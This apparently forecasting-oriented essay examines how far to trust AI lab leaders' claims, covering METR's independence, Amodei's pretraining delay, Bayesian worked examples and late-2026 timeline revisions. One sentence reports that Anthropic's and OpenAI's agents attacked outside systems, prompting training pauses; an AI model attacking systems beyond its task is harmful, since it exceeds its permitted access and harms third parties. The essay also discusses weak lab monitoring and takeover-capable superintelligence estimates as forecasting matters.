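Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline to do an audit. METR has still published findings that embarrassed both labs, which is some reassurance, but doesn't show what a more distant evaluator would have written.

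Even a fully independent evaluator would find some claims hard to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. A risk rating of "low" is harder to verify than the number of transcripts a lab searched, because the rating depends heavily on judgement.

Evaluators can also examine only the labs that give them access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft did not. Suppose two labs each have ten undisclosed problems. One lets auditors examine half of its operations, and they find five. The other gives auditors no access, so they find none. Anthropic appears so often in this record partly because it has given outsiders so much access.

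Lawsuits have a different bias, because they happen where people have fallen out and each side looks for documents that embarrass the other. Musk's lawsuit made the OpenAI founders' emails public, but the public can't read the equivalent emails from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ordinary, truthful messages are also less likely to become well-known exhibits.

### Which way the gaps ran

Most of the gaps made the lab look safer or better run than it was. Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested, and its research had sped up more than a casual reader would have guessed. OpenAI's incident was much larger than it first appeared. Several gaps were omissions or delays. METR still accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk from its July models was low.

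The pattern may partly reflect who does the checking. METR looks for danger, Musk's lawyers looked for broken promises, and few people would spend weeks trying to show that a lab is less dangerous than it says.

None of these checks showed that a warning was too alarming, but Anthropic's statement of November 10 may prove to have been. If the estimate that includes other developers' models is right, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before, and unless it soon speeds up, the company was wrong to say it had met its threshold.

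Labs' figures for how much AI helps their staff may also be too high. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users of its Claude Opus 4.5 model estimated a median speed-up of 2 times. Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that such figures were inflated, in a post reproduced by the forum user wunan. He had some reason for suspicion. In a METR experiment earlier that year, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

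The best example of an overly alarming statement is OpenAI's stated fear in 2019 that people would misuse GPT-2. The model later became public, so anyone could see what people did with it, and settling the question didn't require an auditor.

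## How should a forecaster use what lab leaders say?

Outside checks cover only a few of the claims that lab leaders make, and often come months later. Until then, a forecaster has to decide how far to believe a statement without them. This procedure puts the considerations in a workable order:

1. Restate the claim so that someone could later judge it true or false.
2. Ask what the speaker could know about it.
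3. List the legal, commercial and security limits on the speaker that day.
4. Estimate the likelihood ratio: how likely the speaker would be to use these words if the claim were true, compared with if it were false.
5. Look for acts or documents that agree with the claim or contradict it.

Many remarks, such as a claim that the next model will "change everything", fail the first step because no result could count against them. The forecaster can skip the remaining steps for these remarks.

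### Amodei's six-week delay

In an essay of November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the whole passage. Amodei's main reason was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model. He called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away, and denied that any incident had caused it.

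The passage makes separate claims about an act, its reason and its cost, and a forecaster should not believe them all equally.

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, and now will not start before January 1. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original date was November 20 or later, so the delay had lasted at most ten days when Amodei announced it. Most of the delay was still only planned. Amodei can change his mind, though according to Lotz he has so far only raised the possibility of a longer delay.

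A chief executive knows the training schedule, so the second step is simple here. As for the limits on Amodei, Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, and investors might well consider a false date material. Because he linked the delay to alignment and security, California could also argue that SB 53 covers the statement. Many employees would know if he had made up the delay. Trade secrecy probably explains why he did not describe the model.

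Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced training pauses by early September, after their agents had attacked outside systems. Suppose these precedents had led a forecaster to put the chance of a six-week delay at 20%. A leader who had ordered one might announce it half the time, while one who had not might falsely claim it 1% of the time. The announcement is then 50 times as likely if the delay is real, which raises the estimate to 93%. These percentages are invented, like the others in this example, but the estimate stays high as long as false claims are rare.

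The reason for the delay is much less certain, because a company can easily claim a noble motive for a delay it chose for mundane reasons. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another was suspicious because the delay ends around the time the new Congress is seated. The table compares four possible reasons, assuming the delay is real.

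| Main reason for the delay | Before the essay | Chance that Amodei would give this account | After the account | Chance that Anthropic would also reassign staff | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and alignment | 40% | 80% | 55% | 50% | 76% |
| The run was not ready, or the chips had other work | 40% | 40% | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Publicity | 10% | 80% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| An undisclosed incident | 10% | 20% | 3% | 50% | 5% |

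Amodei's explanation alone raises the chance that safety was the main reason from 40% to 55%. The staff changes are stronger evidence. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. That is a lot to give up if the training run was merely late. The staffing claim comes from the same essay by Amodei, but more than 100 people could contradict it.

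Each explanation would change a different estimate. If the run was not ready, Anthropic's progress may be slightly slower than outsiders thought, and the delay is not evidence that the company cares about safety. A hidden incident would be a reason to raise estimates of risk, but Amodei's denial makes one less likely, since a false denial would be legally risky.

Publicity is harder to rule out. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before the essay, and rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it. One morning's trading proves little, but shareholders do not seem to have seen the delay as a great sacrifice, which makes it a weaker signal of sincerity.

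The security reason became more plausible five days later, when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. A lab with such a model has good reason to worry about theft. Government officials may also have pressed for better security, which would fit Amodei's account even if he was not free to mention it.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a computer model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects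 this restriction to matter more than the delay.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to pause, so it has some reason to find small steps inadequate. Others who want a halt were harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

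Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over a rival, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The commercial cost may not show for a while, since the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice before. In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. ChatGPT came out during those months and made OpenAI famous. The earlier delay makes the stated reason for the new one more believable, although the account of it also comes from Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes does not.

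Forecasters will not be able to verify some of this. No outsider saw the November date before Amodei announced that it had moved, so no outsider can confirm that training would otherwise have started then. Earlier in the year, Anthropic acknowledged that an industry-wide pause would need a credible way to show that labs had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The closest available check is METR, whose six staff with access to Anthropic's internal tools could probably tell if a very large training run began in December.

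A forecaster should therefore be nearly sure that the delay is real and think that safety was probably the main reason. This should shift their forecast of when dangerous AI arrives by a few days.

### When several leaders agree

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call to slow down. The four leaders' agreement may not amount to four pieces of evidence for Amodei's underlying claim that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, even though competitors rarely agree.

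Suppose a forecaster gives that claim a 30% chance and thinks that each leader's support has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. These numbers are only illustrative. If the four voices were independent, the forecaster could multiply the ratios:

*3/7 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 2.17, or about 68%*

However, the last three leaders were responding to Amodei. Suppose that a leader in their position would back the call 88% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, since refusing would look careless. Each endorsement then has a ratio of only 1.1:

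*3/7 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 0.86, or about 46%*

Amodei's statements alone would have raised the estimate to 39%. The other three leaders' statements add 29 percentage points under the first assumption, which treats them as independent, and 7 under the second. Mistakenly treating them as independent therefore inflates the estimate by 22 points.

A refusal would have been more informative. Under the same assumptions, a leader would refuse 12% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 0.6. One refusal after Amodei's essay would have lowered the estimate from 39% to 28%, slightly below where it started.

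The leaders had common reasons to agree. A slowdown that binds every lab lets them all keep their places in the race. They also face similar pressure from their staff. When employees of AI companies published an open letter in July about pacing AI development, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune. Musk and Altman are bitter opponents, so they probably did not coordinate, but they could still have seen the same advantage in praising the essay.

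Their support still deserves a ratio above 1, because each leader sees a different lab's data. A forecaster can ask what each speaker added that the previous ones could not have known. If Hassabis had published figures showing that research at Google DeepMind had also sped up, those figures would have deserved a ratio of at least 1.5, because Amodei could not have known them.

### What moved forecasters in November

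Forecasters can double-count each other's forecasts in the same way. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and several forecasters then came to expect AI to advance much sooner.

The AI Futures Project moved furthest. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For most of 2026, its changes were small and based on measurements:

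- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%.
- In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
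- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly, after adding two kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10 after the METR assessment, reports that all the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

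The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The group used several methods that depend on company statements to different degrees.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 | The measured pace of progress |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
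| Extend the trend in how much AI helps staff | Mid-2028 | Staff's own estimates |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's assessment |

None of these rows depends on an interview or an essay. The staff's own estimates come closest to taking a company's word, and they produced the latest date, so inflated self-reports do not explain the short forecasts. But all the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, every date in the table is too early for the industry as a whole.

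The size of the surprise is also a reason for some caution. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This may mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement is too high, or both. The group wrote quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors.

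Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Amodei early in the year, changed his mind for a wider set of reasons. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he recalled that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

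Mathematics was a major reason. Patel pointed to hundreds of important results, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose AI produced it, so such results are unusually good evidence of what AI can do.

Patel also cited METR and figures that two companies reported about themselves. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its researchers who used AI agents most went from about $1,000 worth of agents' work a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI the researchers used, not how much they achieved with it, and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading.

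Neither company's figures establish that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to AI research, so that claim rests on argument. Patel reasons that AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers it can check, and that much AI research is made up of such problems, because a lab can measure whether a new method trains a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that progress in AI has needed far less new theory than mathematics does.

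Patel asked Amodei in an interview whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected powerful AI within a few years. He remained unconvinced for months, then changed his mind after seeing results that did not depend on Amodei's word.

Ege Erdil saw much of the same evidence but expects full automation to take longer. In a debate with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

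Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI uses a lab's roughly fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently to produce still better AI. Kokotajlo expects the loop to run a long way, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for that. METR's estimate of the current speed of progress cannot settle this, because progress could double in speed and then stall for lack of chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence that matters most to the disagreement.

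Erdil works at Google DeepMind, so insiders don't all hold the same opinion. He also made predictions that anyone can check within about a year. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. A forecaster who averages these views should account for how many of them share a source. If METR revised its estimate down to 1.3 next month, several of the forecasts would probably move together.

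### Defer, ignore or listen selectively

One policy is to *defer to insiders*. The best case for it comes from the same events. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, since labs with inside information had been warning for months that timelines were short. Six weeks before that result, Anthropic's published test report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. A forecaster who believed Anthropic in September would have been closer to METR's eventual answer than Greenblatt or METR's team.

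But a forecaster who defers to insiders has to choose which one. Deferring to Musk in 2024 would have meant expecting AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Erdil and Amodei both now work at frontier labs, and their timelines differ by more than a decade. The best example in favor of deferring is a written figure about the company's own research, which is much easier to get right than the date of AGI.

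The opposite policy is to ignore insiders and use only what outsiders can test or read for themselves. A forecaster who does this never has to guess at motives, and cannot mistake four endorsements of a claim for four independent discoveries. There is enough public evidence to show that AI is advancing very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used METR's tests of publicly available models and found, without needing any lab's internal data, that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast. Published proofs are even better evidence of progress.

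Public models lag behind internal ones. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure, so outsiders may fall further behind.

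The third policy is to *rely on leaders only for facts they alone can see*, such as training schedules, internal test scores and incidents, and on other people for the rest. A forecaster reading Amodei's November essay would accept the delay and the staff changes more or less as he described them, and use a model like Lifland's to judge how much they matter. Amodei's belief that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" is an opinion about the future, and Lifland, who thinks many years of slowdown would be necessary, disagrees.

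This policy is the best of the three, but leaders still choose which facts to reveal. It helps to prefer figures that a lab publishes regularly, because a gap in the series is easy to notice.

The policy is also too strict if it means ignoring every forecast and opinion. A leader who becomes more alarmed may have seen something, and a forecaster can ask what it was. In September, Amodei said that AI was advancing "drastically faster". He gave no measurement, and the remark was easy to dismiss as rhetoric. A forecaster who treated it as a clue to Anthropic's internal results would have been almost eight weeks ahead of METR's report.
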